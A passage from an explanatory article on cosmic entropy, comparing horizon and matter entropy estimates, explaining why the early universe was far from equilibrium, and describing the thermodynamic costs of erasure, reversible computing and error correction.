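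The other method counts everything inside the event horizon and adds the horizon's own entropy. Matter constantly leaves this smaller region, and the horizon's growing area accounts for the loss. The two totals should not be combined, because a galaxy that has crossed the horizon would be counted twice, once as a galaxy in the comoving volume and again in the horizon's larger area.

The first two columns of figures below come from Egan and Lineweaver. All values are in units of k.

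| Component | Observable universe | Event horizon and interior | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 9.5 × 10⁷⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁷⁸ | – |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 7.1 × 10⁸¹ | 2.7 × 10⁸⁰ | – |
| Cosmic background radiation | 5.4 × 10⁸⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁸⁸ | Observable universe: 5.2 × 10⁸⁹ (Profumo) |
| Neutrinos from the early universe | 5.2 × 10⁸⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁸⁸ | – |
| Stellar black holes | 5.9 × 10⁹⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁹⁶ | Observable universe: 5 × 10⁹⁶ or 3 × 10¹⁰¹ (Profumo) |
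| Supermassive black holes | 3.1 × 10¹⁰⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁰³ | Observable universe: 2.1 × 10¹⁰⁴ (Izaurieta); 9 × 10¹⁰¹ or 2 × 10¹⁰³ (Profumo) |
| Event horizon | Not included | 2.6 × 10¹²² | 2.95 × 10¹²² (Izaurieta); 2.99 × 10¹²² (Profumo) |

The first entry for stars corrects an error in Egan and Lineweaver, who give 9.5 × 10⁸⁰ k, although their entropy density multiplied by their volume is a tenth of that. Their horizon entropy is lower than the later estimates mainly because they used a higher present expansion rate, which brings the horizon closer.

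The figures for black holes are much less certain than those for radiation. Profumo and colleagues give two values for each kind of black hole, one in their detailed calculation and another in their summary table. Their two values for stellar black holes differ by a factor of more than 10,000. For supermassive black holes, their detailed calculation gives 9 × 10¹⁰¹ k, about 360 times smaller than Egan and Lineweaver's value.

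That lower value is hard to reconcile with the total mass of such holes. Izaurieta and colleagues adopt an average of 4.2 × 10⁵ solar masses per cubic megaparsec, or nearly 5 × 10¹⁸ solar masses in the observable universe. If every hole had 10⁷ solar masses, the bottom of the range that Profumo and colleagues considered, the total entropy would still be about 5 × 10¹⁰² k. The same total mass in larger holes would have more entropy, and Egan and Lineweaver found that holes of around 10⁹ solar masses contribute the most. A total near 10¹⁰⁴ k is therefore more plausible.

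Profumo and colleagues calculate that enormous black holes left over from the early universe could add as much as 10¹¹⁸ k of entropy if the smoothness of the background radiation were the only observation limiting them. That total would come from about one black hole in the whole observable universe. Dark matter could rival the horizon's entropy only if it had something like 10³² kinds of particle, which they describe as highly speculative. Without such extremes, the horizon has at least 10¹⁸ times as much entropy as everything inside it.

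The choice of method also affects the predicted future entropy. In the comoving volume, nearly all the entropy ends up in thin radiation as black holes evaporate. Only the event-horizon method gives an upper limit of 3.3 × 10¹²² k. This limit determines how many bits a civilization could erase, so that number depends on whether the horizon's entropy is real.

### What the entropy of the horizon means

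The entropy of a gas depends on the number of its microscopic states, but nobody has shown what the corresponding states of a cosmological horizon are. String theorists have counted the states of certain idealised black holes and obtained the entropy given by the area formula. Mühlmann writes that there is no satisfactory equivalent count for de Sitter space and calls the claim that empty space has maximum entropy a conjecture.

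One response is to leave the horizon's entropy out of the total. Izaurieta and colleagues count it separately because it depends on the observer, and they note that Roger Penrose would not count it at all. They show that expansion produces more entropy than any other process if the horizon is included, with black hole growth adding a negligible amount, but that black holes produce nearly all the entropy if it is left out. They conclude that nobody should attribute to the universe a "goal" of producing entropy, because that goal would change with the choice of what to count.

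Without the horizon's entropy, the entropy that an observer confined to one static patch can measure would fall whenever a star left the patch, violating the second law. This is a good reason to accept that the horizon's entropy *changes* by E/T when energy crosses it, but a weaker reason to think that the total, 3.3 × 10¹²² k, counts anything.

On the most literal reading, about e to the power 3.3 × 10¹²² quantum states are enough to describe everything that can happen in the patch, including its matter, black holes and horizon. Empty space is then the condition in which all these states are equally likely. This seems to conflict with the horizon's temperature, because in an ordinary warm body high-energy states are less likely than low-energy ones.

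Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain how the two can agree. A particle of energy E at the centre of the patch lowers the horizon entropy by E/T, so only a fraction e^(−E/kT) of all the states includes such a particle. If every state is equally likely, that fraction is also the probability of finding the particle, and it is exactly the probability expected at temperature T. The state-counting view can thus account for the temperature, although this does not prove that the states exist.

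In quantum theory, fields just inside and just outside a boundary are correlated at arbitrarily short distances, which makes the entropy of a region infinite. The quantities measurable in a region form what mathematicians call a *von Neumann algebra*. Without gravity, the algebra of a static patch is of Type III, for which no entropy can be defined.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues added weak gravity and an observer who carries a clock. They defined every measurement by the observer's clock because de Sitter space has no distant edge from which to time events. This changes the algebra to Type II₁. The standard example of this type is an infinite collection of qubits (quantum bits), nearly all of them almost perfectly entangled with partners out of reach. Their total entropy is infinite, but the difference in entropy between two states can be finite, and one state has more entropy than any other.

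In the static patch, this maximum-entropy state is empty de Sitter space, with the observer's energy in a thermal distribution at the horizon temperature T. For states in which the observer's clock keeps good time, the entropy agrees with the sum of horizon entropy and ordinary entropy, apart from an unknown constant. The clock does not keep good time in the maximum-entropy state itself, where its reading is uncertain by about ħ/(kT), or 110 billion years.

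The unknown constant is the main limitation. The mathematics assigns zero entropy to the maximum-entropy state and negative entropy to every other state, so it ranks the states but cannot produce the figure 3.3 × 10¹²² k. The work also applies only in the limit of very weak gravity, where the horizon entropy becomes infinite. It strengthens the case that empty space has the maximum entropy, but does not establish how many states there are.

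The ranking depends on how one describes the observer. *Algebras, Regions, and Observers* (2023) stresses that the observer's energy must have a lower limit. Without one, the algebra is of Type II∞, which has no state of maximum entropy. This condition is mild, since an object whose energy had no lower limit could release energy for ever. The 2022 calculation also allowed the horizon to grow or shrink only evenly in all directions, while real gravitational waves distort it unevenly. *Generalized Entropy is von Neumann Entropy II* (2026) includes these distortions and argues that a more complete model of the observer still leads to a Type II₁ algebra.

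Attempts to calculate the total directly have met a different problem. Gibbons and Hawking derived the horizon entropy from a sum over possible shapes of space and time, in which a four-dimensional sphere makes the largest contribution. The leading term reproduces the area formula, but in four dimensions the next correction multiplies the result by −1, and a number of states cannot be negative. Mühlmann describes recent work in which adding an observer to the calculation cancels this factor. She also reports a rival conjecture that the algebra is of Type I, the kind that appears in ordinary quantum mechanics. Entropy in such an algebra has no arbitrary constant, so a proof of the conjecture would let physicists ask whether the number of states matches the area of the horizon.

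## Why the hot, uniform early universe was not in its final state

When the universe was about 380,000 years old, its matter and radiation shared a temperature of about 3,000 K, which varied from place to place by only about one part in 100,000. Stars, planets and life formed later, even though the universe had already reached heat death by the test of the two litres of water. Light from earlier times cannot reach us, but *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) points to reliable indirect evidence that the universe had been even smoother before.

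According to David Wallace's *Gravity, entropy, and cosmology* (2009), the early universe is puzzling because it seems to have been in equilibrium, and a system in equilibrium should stay there. The high entropy of a hot, uniform gas is not enough to create the puzzle, since expansion raises the entropy of a gas and cooling lowers it. The protons and neutrons now in stars have lost entropy since then, by about 25 k each in Wallace's rough estimate. He assumes too high a density for the early gas, and the correct density makes the loss about 37 k. Something else must therefore have gained more entropy than this matter lost.

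### Matter that had not yet clumped

In an ordinary gas, the flow of heat evens out differences in temperature. In a gas held together by its own gravity, it can increase them. Wallace shows why with a uniform ball of N particles, whose entropy depends on its radius R and its kinetic energy K:

S = Nk(3 ln R + (3/2) ln K) + constant.

As the ball contracts, the first term falls, but the second rises because the particles speed up as they move inwards. For a fixed negative total energy E, the entropy is greatest when K = −E and the gravitational energy is 2E. A ball that starts at absolute zero reaches this maximum after shrinking to only half its original radius.

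To contract further, the gas must lose heat. For every joule that leaves, gravity releases two, and the joule that remains warms the gas, so losing heat makes the gas hotter. Suppose the core of the ball and its envelope start at the same temperature and a little heat passes outwards. The core contracts and warms while the envelope expands and cools, which makes the heat flow faster. A uniform temperature is therefore not a stable equilibrium. Astronomers call this the gravothermal catastrophe, and it appears to occur in globular clusters, which are dense balls of about a million old stars.

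Clumped matter usually ends up with less entropy than it had when it was spread out. The gain is in the radiation it emits. Wallace imagines two or three solar masses of iron, which has no nuclear fuel to burn, scattered through a box 100 light-years across. As the iron collapses into a neutron star, it fills the box with radiation that has an entropy of about 10⁴⁵ joules per kelvin, some 10¹⁶ times that of the star. Black holes are the exception, because there the collapsed object itself has most of the entropy. If a little extra matter turns the neutron star into a black hole, the area formula gives the hole about 10⁵⁵ joules per kelvin. (Wallace's own figure, 10⁶², is too high.)

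Roger Penrose has argued since the 1970s that the early universe was special because its matter was spread evenly. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* retells his argument by comparing two moments. One second after the beginning, space was almost perfectly smooth. If the universe later stopped expanding and collapsed, it would again be very dense one second before the end, but billions of years of clumping would have filled it with black holes. Entropy would have risen throughout the time between the two moments, so the smooth state must have had much lower entropy than the collapsing one.

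Penrose also proposed a way to measure the difference. Part of the curvature of spacetime, called the Weyl curvature, describes how gravity stretches and squeezes objects even where there is no matter. It is zero in a perfectly uniform universe and becomes nonzero when matter clumps together. Penrose conjectured that it was zero at the beginning of the universe but has no limit inside black holes. *From entropy to gravitational entropy* (Guha, 2023) reviews attempts to write a formula for entropy in terms of Weyl curvature. The existing proposals work only for certain kinds of spacetime, and none yet covers both black holes and the growth of cosmic structure.

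Black holes do have an agreed entropy formula, and Izaurieta and colleagues use it to estimate how much more entropy the smooth early universe could have had. When the universe was one second old, the largest region whose parts could have affected one another contained energy equivalent to about 2 × 10⁵ solar masses. They imagine that all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, about 7.5 × 10²² solar masses, had collapsed at that moment into black holes of that mass. There would have been 3.7 × 10¹⁷ black holes with an entropy of 4.2 × 10⁸⁷ k each, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰⁵ k in total. That is about five times the entropy that has accumulated since, excluding the cosmic event horizon. Their own estimate of the entropy of today's black holes is lower, and using it raises the ratio to nearly eight.

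This figure is best read as a low estimate. Almost all the energy at one second was radiation, and each such region contained only about 0.03 solar masses of ordinary matter, so no black hole could have gathered 2 × 10⁵ solar masses of ordinary matter in time. If everything in each region had collapsed, including the radiation, the black holes would have had a total entropy of roughly 10¹¹² k.

The second law allowed gravitational collapse, but the pressure of the gas prevented it. As Frautschi explains, the particles of the early universe moved at nearly the speed of light, and their pressure tended to blow apart any region that was slightly denser than its surroundings. Gravity could have overcome this pressure only if the universe had started out very uneven.

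### Hydrogen that had not yet burned

The early universe also contained unused nuclear fuel. When two protons and two neutrons fuse into a helium nucleus, there are fewer free particles, which lowers the entropy. Fusion also releases about 7 million electronvolts (MeV) per proton or neutron, which creates photons and raises the entropy. At high temperatures each photon takes more energy to create, so the released energy creates fewer photons.

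Frautschi estimates the temperature at which the two effects balance by assigning every particle an entropy of k and every photon an energy of 3kT. N free protons and neutrons then have entropy kN. After fusion, the helium nuclei have entropy kN/4 and the new photons have entropy kN × 7 MeV/(3kT). The total entropy is the same before and after fusion when kT is 28/9 MeV, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ K. In the thin gas of the early universe, each proton or neutron had much more entropy than k, so the actual balance temperature was lower, around 3 × 10⁹ K.

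Above that temperature, free protons and neutrons were the equilibrium state. Below it, equilibrium required fusion, at first into helium and eventually into iron, but the universe was expanding too fast for the reactions to keep up. Frautschi gives four reasons why they stopped early: free neutrons decayed, no stable nucleus with five particles existed as the next step, the matter thinned out, and protons repelled one another. About a quarter of the matter by mass became helium, and nearly all the rest remained hydrogen. Lineweaver and Egan (2008) point out in *Life, gravity and the second law of thermodynamics* that in a universe with denser matter and slower expansion, fusion could have turned all the hydrogen into iron and left nothing for stars to burn.

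Rovelli (2018), in *Where was past low-entropy?*, uses a piston to explain how expansion can take matter out of equilibrium. If someone slowly pulls a piston out of a cylinder of gas and slowly pushes it back, the gas returns to its original temperature. If the piston moves quickly, fewer molecules strike it on the way out than on the way in, and the gas ends up hotter. Nothing outside the universe can move a piston, so Rovelli attaches his to a spring. The gas may start in equilibrium, but the spring has far more energy than it would have in equilibrium and gradually passes it to the gas. The spring corresponds to the scale factor a(t), and even a single variable can keep a whole system far from equilibrium if it holds enough energy.

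Wallace points out that if no fusion had happened during the fast expansion, the actual entropy of the matter would have stayed constant while the entropy available through fusion increased. Expansion thus created negentropy by raising the maximum possible entropy. The fusion that did happen was irreversible. If a perfectly uniform universe collapsed again, its share of helium would first rise above a quarter, and the nuclei would break up only later, at much higher temperatures.

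The entropy that hydrogen can yield depends on where the heat goes. According to Frautschi, starlight leaves a surface at about 5,000 K with about 5 × 10⁶ photons for each proton or neutron that has fused, and so carries an entropy of roughly 5 × 10⁶ k. The same energy, 7 MeV per proton or neutron, would produce about 3 × 10¹⁰ k if it were delivered to the background radiation at today's 2.7 K. Expansion therefore increased the entropy that hydrogen can still yield, both by leaving it unburnt and by cooling the surroundings into which stars now shine.

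### How expansion opened new gaps

Stray electrons kept matter and radiation at about the same temperature for roughly ten million years. Once the two stopped exchanging much heat, matter cooled faster. Radiation cools as 1/a, but a gas of free atoms cools as 1/a², because each atom's momentum falls as 1/a and its kinetic energy depends on the square of its momentum. When the universe was about 180 million years old, the radiation was at 57 K, and gas that no star had yet warmed was at about 8 K.

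An engine could have run on this difference only briefly. Heating one of those atoms to the temperature of the radiation would have produced less than 2 k of entropy, whereas fusing a proton yields millions of k. The cooling was more important because it helped matter clump. Lineweaver and Egan note that the energy of random motion falls as 1/a², while the gravitational energy holding matter together falls only as 1/a, so gravity eventually dominates.

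Expansion also created the gap that Frautschi found between the maximum entropy of a causal region and its actual entropy. Izaurieta and colleagues also trace this idea to a 1975 article by David Layzer. For a universe of critical density filled with radiation, *Entropic Principles* gives the maximum as roughly the radiation's entropy to the power 4/3, with both in units of k. Frautschi finds that the maximum and actual entropies were about equal at 10⁻⁴³ seconds, the earliest time at which known physics might apply. By one second, the maximum was about 3 × 10²¹ times the actual entropy of the region's particles.

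Penrose objects to explanations in which the universe's maximum possible entropy rises as it expands. He argues that the full set of possible states already includes universes of every size, so it does not grow with time. Wallace agrees, but concludes that if size can vary, a universe whose size is changing rapidly is not in equilibrium. Only the early universe's small-scale motions were in equilibrium, and expansion could disrupt that by happening faster than they could adjust.

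### Whether gravity or expansion explains the difference

Lineweaver and Egan trace every source of free energy in the universe to matter that had not yet clumped. *Solutions to the Cosmic Initial Entropy Problem without Equilibrium Initial Conditions* (Patel and Lineweaver, 2017) states that, for this to be true, gravitational collapse must have caused all the increase in entropy since the first fraction of a second. The formation of helium in the first minutes is a counterexample, because it raised the entropy while matter was still almost perfectly uniform.

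The Sun is a second difficulty for the gravitational account. A typical star contracts for about 10⁷ years and then shines by fusion for about 10¹⁰ years at a similar power, so fusion produces about a thousand times as much light as contraction does. Wallace compares gravity to the spark that ignites a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen. Gravity starts the fusion, which would otherwise take at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years in a cold cloud of hydrogen, but the hydrogen is the fuel.

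He illustrates this with a cloud that collapses into a star, burns its fuel, becomes a white dwarf and then takes on a little more matter, which makes it explode. The explosion leaves no remnant, and the matter is a thin cloud again. Clumping has therefore produced no lasting change, but entropy has risen because many of the protons are now in heavier nuclei. The gravitational account would be correct in a static universe of evenly spread iron atoms, because stars there could shine only by contracting.

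Rovelli goes further and attributes nearly all the irreversibility we observe to expansion. He imagines a universe with Newton's gravity, in which gravitational waves and irregularly curved space cannot exist. Stars would still form and burn there, so their power cannot come from the special smoothness of space that Penrose emphasises.

Wallace and Rovelli have the better case on sunlight and life. But most of the universe's entropy is in black holes, which have far more than all the starlight ever emitted and exist because matter started out unclumped. The two causes also depend on each other, since a contracting cloud can shed heat only if expansion has made its surroundings colder than the cloud. Wallace credits both in his conclusion.

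Neither cause explains why the universe began to expand so evenly. *Entropic Principles* replies to Penrose that the gap between actual and maximum entropy follows from the law of gravity and doesn't measure how improbable the universe is. If something raised the entropy of today's radiation to the present maximum of about 10¹²⁰ k, the extra energy would change the expansion, and the maximum would become 10¹⁶⁰ k. This is correct for radiation, but Penrose compares the smooth universe with one full of black holes, and existing matter could form those without extra energy.

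The same paper acknowledges that the gap is the *flatness problem* in another form. A universe that starts even slightly above the critical density soon collapses, and one slightly below it soon thins out too much for galaxies to form. To last long enough for life, the universe must have matched the critical density to about 60 decimal places at 10⁻⁴³ seconds, unless some process later drove it toward that density.

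In one version of the expansion account, the physicist Victor Stenger proposed that the universe began as a tiny sphere with the greatest entropy possible for its size, and that expansion then made room for order. Luke Barnes raises a related objection in *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life*, saying that this has at best "traded the entropy problem for the flatness problem", because the calculation works only if space is exactly flat. He adds that a sphere of that size would by now have grown no larger than a grain of sand. Making our universe would take about 10⁹⁰ such spheres, all starting to expand within about 10⁻⁴⁸ seconds of one another, so Barnes concludes that the uniform expansion Stenger assumes is itself what needs explaining.

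This objection defeats Stenger's argument but only limits Wallace's and Rovelli's. Wallace and Rovelli both explain where the negentropy was, taking the smooth expansion as given. Wallace deliberately leaves aside whether the initial state was improbable, and Rovelli accepts that it was special.

The leading explanation for the smoothness is *inflation*, a brief burst of accelerating expansion in the first fraction of a second. In this theory, a field with nearly uniform energy, which could not clump, turned into evenly spread particles, some of which could later clump. Inflation would also have driven the universe towards the critical density. But the field must have started in a very orderly state, and Patel and Lineweaver cite an estimate of only about 10¹² k for its entropy. Barnes describes a survey of randomly generated models in which at most about 0.1 per cent of starting points led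 to inflation that began and ended successfully. *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (2025) still describes whether inflation can explain the early smoothness as controversial.

Patel and Lineweaver question whether an orderly beginning needs a special explanation. Equilibrium is the likely end of a process because systems move through their possible states and spend most of their time in the most common kind. A true beginning has no earlier process before it, and nobody knows the probabilities of different beginnings. This weakens the claim that the smooth start was extremely unlikely, but it also prevents anyone from showing that it was likely.

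### The first equilibrium and the last

The table compares the universe at 380,000 years with the nearly empty de Sitter space that it approaches.

| Feature | Early universe | Final equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | About 3,000 K, uniform to one part in 100,000 | About 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K throughout |
| Matter | Almost evenly spread and able to clump | Essentially none within the horizon |
| Nuclear fuel | About 75 per cent hydrogen by mass | None |
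| Effect of further expansion | Cools matter and radiation at different rates | Opens no new differences |
| Entropy of the event horizon | About 3.5 × 10¹¹⁷ k | 3.3 × 10¹²² k, the maximum |

In the early universe, the event horizon was about 57 million light-years away. Its final distance is about 300 times greater, and horizon entropy grows with the square of the distance, so the early universe had only about a hundred-thousandth of its final horizon entropy.

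In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) discuss whether a civilization should wait for a colder universe before computing. They write that after the civilization had used every available difference, the contents of the universe would look "much like the early universe before structure formation". This is right about the temperature of matter, because everything has thermalised in both cases.

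Despite this resemblance, the early universe still had energy available from gravity and fusion. Almost none of its matter had clumped. Bennett and colleagues call their end state a "non-gravitational heat death", which leaves open whether anyone has also used the energy available from further clumping, but much of the matter would have passed through stars and black holes by then. Three quarters of the early universe's ordinary matter was also still hydrogen, which a civilization that had used everything would have burned.

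The two states also differ in how much their entropy could still grow. The event horizon is already close to its final entropy, so a civilization that finished using its matter billions of years from now would live in a universe close to its maximum entropy. The background radiation would still be cooling, which would create a temperature difference between it and any matter kept warm, but expansion could not replace the hydrogen already used.

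## How computation uses up the distance from equilibrium

A computer needs negentropy to get rid of the entropy that comes from erasing bits, from hardware faults and from running at a useful speed. Calculation by itself need not produce any entropy.

### What it costs to reset a bit

A simple memory is a box with a partition down the middle and one gas molecule inside. The molecule stands for 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. To reset a bit of unknown value to 0, a machine removes the partition and slowly pushes in a piston from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. A single molecule at temperature T in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, so halving the volume takes kT ln 2 of work. The molecule has the same energy at the end as at the start, so all of this work leaves the box as heat.

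Bennett and colleagues derive the minimum work needed to reset any kind of memory from conservation of energy and the second law. Resetting N random bits to blank lowers their entropy from Nk ln 2 to zero, so it must raise the entropy of something else by at least Nk ln 2. If only a heat bath at temperature T is available, which gains entropy Q/T when it absorbs heat Q, then Q must be at least NkT ln 2. A blank memory has the same energy as a random one, so all of this heat must first be supplied as work.

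This is *Landauer's bound*, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. It is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature (300 K) and 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit at the 2.725 K of today's background radiation. Landauer's argument applies to every operation in which two or more logical states lead to the same next state. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the input cannot be recovered from an output of 0.

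The box also shows when erasure is wasteful. Suppose the operator knows that the molecule is on the left. Removing the partition lets it move through the whole box, which needlessly adds k ln 2 of entropy, and the piston must then do the same work as before. Bennett (2011) explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that erasing a random bit moves existing entropy out of the memory and can be thermodynamically reversible, while erasing a bit whose value follows from known data creates new entropy. Ordinary processors constantly create entropy this way, because the intermediate results they erase all follow from the calculation's input.

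Landauer's bound helped to explain why Maxwell's demon doesn't violate the second law of thermodynamics. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being, later called a demon, that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so creates a temperature difference, seemingly without doing work. In Leo Szilard's 1929 version, the demon finds out which half of a box a single molecule is in and lets it push a piston outwards, which yields kT ln 2 of work. But the demon's memory now contains one random bit, and resetting it takes at least kT ln 2 of work, so the full cycle produces no net gain.

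The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected that this explains nothing. They argued that if the demon obeys the second law, that law is enough to defeat it, and if it does not, no rule about information can help. Bennett largely concedes the point but thinks the bound is still useful because it shows where the demon must give off heat. He rejects their further claim that a demon could avoid erasure by running one program when the molecule is on the left and another when it is on the right. Both programs end by returning to the same first instruction, which erases the machine's record of which program it ran.

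### One bit of negentropy for one bit erased

Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with the temperature of the heat bath. Bennett and colleagues argue that negentropy, the gap between a system's maximum entropy and its actual entropy, is a more basic resource than energy, because one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any background temperature. A reservoir with negentropy S_max − S can therefore absorb the entropy of (S_max − S)/(k ln 2) random bits.

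Take two blocks of equal heat capacity C, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K. A perfect engine running between them supplies work to reset bits, and the heat from the resetting goes into the cold block. This can continue until the blocks reach the same temperature. No energy has left them, so that temperature is the average, 250 K. Their entropy has changed by

C ln(250/400) + C ln(250/100) = −0.470C + 0.916C = 0.446C.

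Dividing by k ln 2 gives 0.64 C/k bits, or about 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits for blocks with a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kelvin. If the blocks had simply touched, they would also have ended at 250 K, but without erasing anything.

Landauer's bound gives the same answer in more steps. If the engine runs first and stores its work, both blocks reach 200 K and the work is C × 100 K. Using that work to erase bits then warms the blocks from 200 K to 250 K. Each bit takes more work to erase as the blocks warm, and the total number of bits erased is 2C ln(250/200)/(k ln 2), which is 0.64 C/k.

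If the blocks had started at 4 K and 1 K with the same heat capacity, they would have erased the same number of bits with a hundredth of the energy. The heat capacity of real materials falls at low temperatures, which would reduce the number. The sky's temperature does not appear in the calculation because no heat went there. It matters only to a civilization that releases its waste heat to the sky, and the argument for waiting until the universe is colder depends on that case.

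Erasing a bit does not have to use up energy. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) cites a proposal by Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett for erasing bits into a reservoir of aligned spins. The erasure uses up angular momentum instead, because the spins lose their alignment as they take in entropy.

In an ideal exchange, the total negentropy does not change. The reservoir loses one bit of negentropy and the memory gains one, since a blank bit is itself a store of negentropy. The total falls when something randomises the memory again.

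### Computing without erasing

In 1973 Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing its intermediate results. To do this, it needs gates that lose no information, such as the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The gate flips the third bit if the first two are both 1 and otherwise changes nothing, so applying it twice restores the original values. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which remain available.

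A machine built from such gates accumulates intermediate results that nobody wants. Bennett's method removes them in three stages:

1. **Compute.** The machine runs the calculation forwards and keeps every intermediate result.
2. **Copy.** It adds the answer to a blank register. Subtracting the answer would undo this step, so copying onto blank memory is also reversible.
3. **Undo.** It runs the calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its blank state and leaves only the input and the copied answer.

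Suppose a calculation produces a million intermediate bits and a 100-bit answer. A conventional machine that overwrites the intermediate results erases about a million bits. A reversible machine erases none and fills 100 blank bits with the answer, but it takes about twice as many steps and needs memory for the intermediate results. Grochow and Wolpert list decades of work on trading time against memory in *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, and Bennett says the reversible version need not use much more time or memory than the conventional one.

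Even a reversible machine has some thermodynamic costs. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) points out that it must store extra information, and that clearing this information for the next run has a thermodynamic cost. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, make a similar point about replacing an old input with a new one. These costs depend on how much information the user permanently discards, not on the number of steps. A user who keeps the input and the program can even remove an old answer without this cost, by recalculating it and subtracting.

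Physicists have designed two kinds of machine that could in principle work this way. In the *ballistic* computer of Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, ideal, frictionless billiard balls carry the bits and their collisions act as gates. Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, recounts Bennett's finding that this design is extremely fragile. Even the changes in gravity caused by turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within about a hundred collisions.

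A *Brownian* computer uses random thermal motion instead. Its parts jiggle forwards and backwards through the steps of the calculation, and a weak driving force makes forward steps slightly more common. Bennett's real-world example is RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes. As the force weakens, the machine slows down and the entropy it produces per step approaches zero.

### Why errors force erasure

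Both designs assume that the machine never leaves its intended path. Real hardware sometimes flips a bit, and reversible logic cannot remove the resulting uncertainty. Levitin and Toffoli (2007), in *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing*, show that correcting errors must raise the entropy of something else by at least the entropy that the noise introduced. For a bit that is wrong with probability ε, this is

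−ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits. An error rate of one in a thousand gives 0.011 bits rather than 0.001, because the machine must also find out which bits are wrong.

*Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, a 1996 paper by Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, proves that error correction cannot be avoided. Its theorem applies to a circuit of reversible gates that receives all its bits, including any blank ones, at the start. At every time step, noise flips each bit with probability p. The information in the memory is its number of bits, n, minus its entropy in bits. Reversible gates leave this quantity unchanged because they only rearrange the possible states. Each step of noise reduces it to at most (1 − 2p)² of its previous value, so at most n(1 − 2p)²ᵐ bits of information remain after m steps.

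With p = 0.001, a memory of a billion bits has less than one bit of information left after about 5,200 steps. A memory of 10¹⁸ bits lasts only twice as long. Even a memory of 10¹²² bits, close to the entropy of the cosmic horizon, would have one bit of information left after about 70,000 steps. The size of a useful circuit must therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The paper that proves the theorem also shows that exponential growth is enough. To run for d steps, its circuit begins with 3ᵈ copies of each bit. After every step it groups the copies in threes, takes a majority vote in each group and keeps only the result. The discarded bits hold the record of which copies were wrong. The extra copies are a store of negentropy, and each round uses up two thirds of what is left. Setting aside blank bits for later does not help, because the noise randomises them before they are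 used.

Supplying fresh blank bits during the calculation removes the limit. Ben Or, Gottesman and Hassidim (2013) found in *Quantum Refrigerator* that a different kind of noise can also remove it for quantum computers. If noise drives qubits towards complete randomness, a computer with n qubits can run for a time that grows only as the logarithm of n. If the noise destroys only quantum superpositions, blank qubits survive in storage, and the time can grow as a power of n. If the qubits tend to decay to a low-energy state, the noise itself can refresh them, and the time can grow exponentially with n.

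The computer in this last result is out of equilibrium, because it has a power supply and somewhere to put its entropy. The model assumes perfect gates that can do work without using up free energy, and decay carries the energy away to cold surroundings.

Noise also erases information in reversible cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to their neighbours' states under a reversible rule. Taati (2021), in *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything*, showed that if every cell in an infinite grid is noisy, any patch n cells wide becomes indistinguishable from random noise after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n. This happens because the rule can spread entropy but cannot remove it. Taati leaves open whether such a grid could still do some useful calculation reliably.

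Google's Willow quantum chip erases information as part of error correction. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) describes using 49 data qubits to store one protected qubit. In each cycle, 48 other qubits check groups of neighbouring data qubits for errors without revealing the stored value. The machine then reads and resets these 48 qubits for the next cycle.

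About 8.7 per cent of the four-qubit checks signal an error. A yes-or-no signal with that frequency has an entropy of 0.43 bits, so the 48 checks produce at most about 20 bits of new randomness per cycle. A cycle takes 1.1 microseconds on Google's similar 72-qubit chip. At that rate, erasing 20 bits per cycle at 300 K would release at least about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts of heat. That power is tiny, but the erasure must continue for as long as the memory is in use.

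The protected qubit lasted about 291 microseconds on average, compared with 119 for the best individual qubit on the chip, and had an error rate of 0.143 per cent per cycle. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) notes that later work has reduced such errors further. Each time the code's square grid of data qubits was made two qubits wider, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.14. If that trend continued, a 51 × 51 grid would bring the rate below 10⁻¹⁰. It would have 2,600 checks per cycle, about 54 times as many as Willow's grid, for an error rate more than ten million times lower. Greater reliability therefore requires more erasure, but the amount of erasure grows much more slowly than the error rate falls.

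At extreme speeds, even rare errors produce enormous heat. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* considers a hypothetical laptop that performs about 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To avoid overheating, it must make fewer than one error per 10¹⁰ operations. Even then, it would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's power output, to remove its errors.

Cooling a computer can reduce its errors, and Bennett and colleagues point out that it does not have to waste negentropy. A battery can drive a heat pump that makes one body colder and another warmer, and an engine powered by the temperature difference can later recharge the battery.

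### The cost of speed

A Brownian computer needs a stronger push to run faster, so it produces more entropy per step. Earley proves that this holds for any reversible computer in thermal contact with its surroundings, quantum or classical. A step that takes time t produces at least a/t of entropy, where the constant a depends on the machine, so doubling the speed doubles this minimum.

Running very slowly is not the answer, because errors keep accumulating. If they occur at a constant rate, they add an entropy bt during each step. The constant b covers the whole machine, including memory that the step does not use. The total cost of a step is

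s(t) = a/t + bt.

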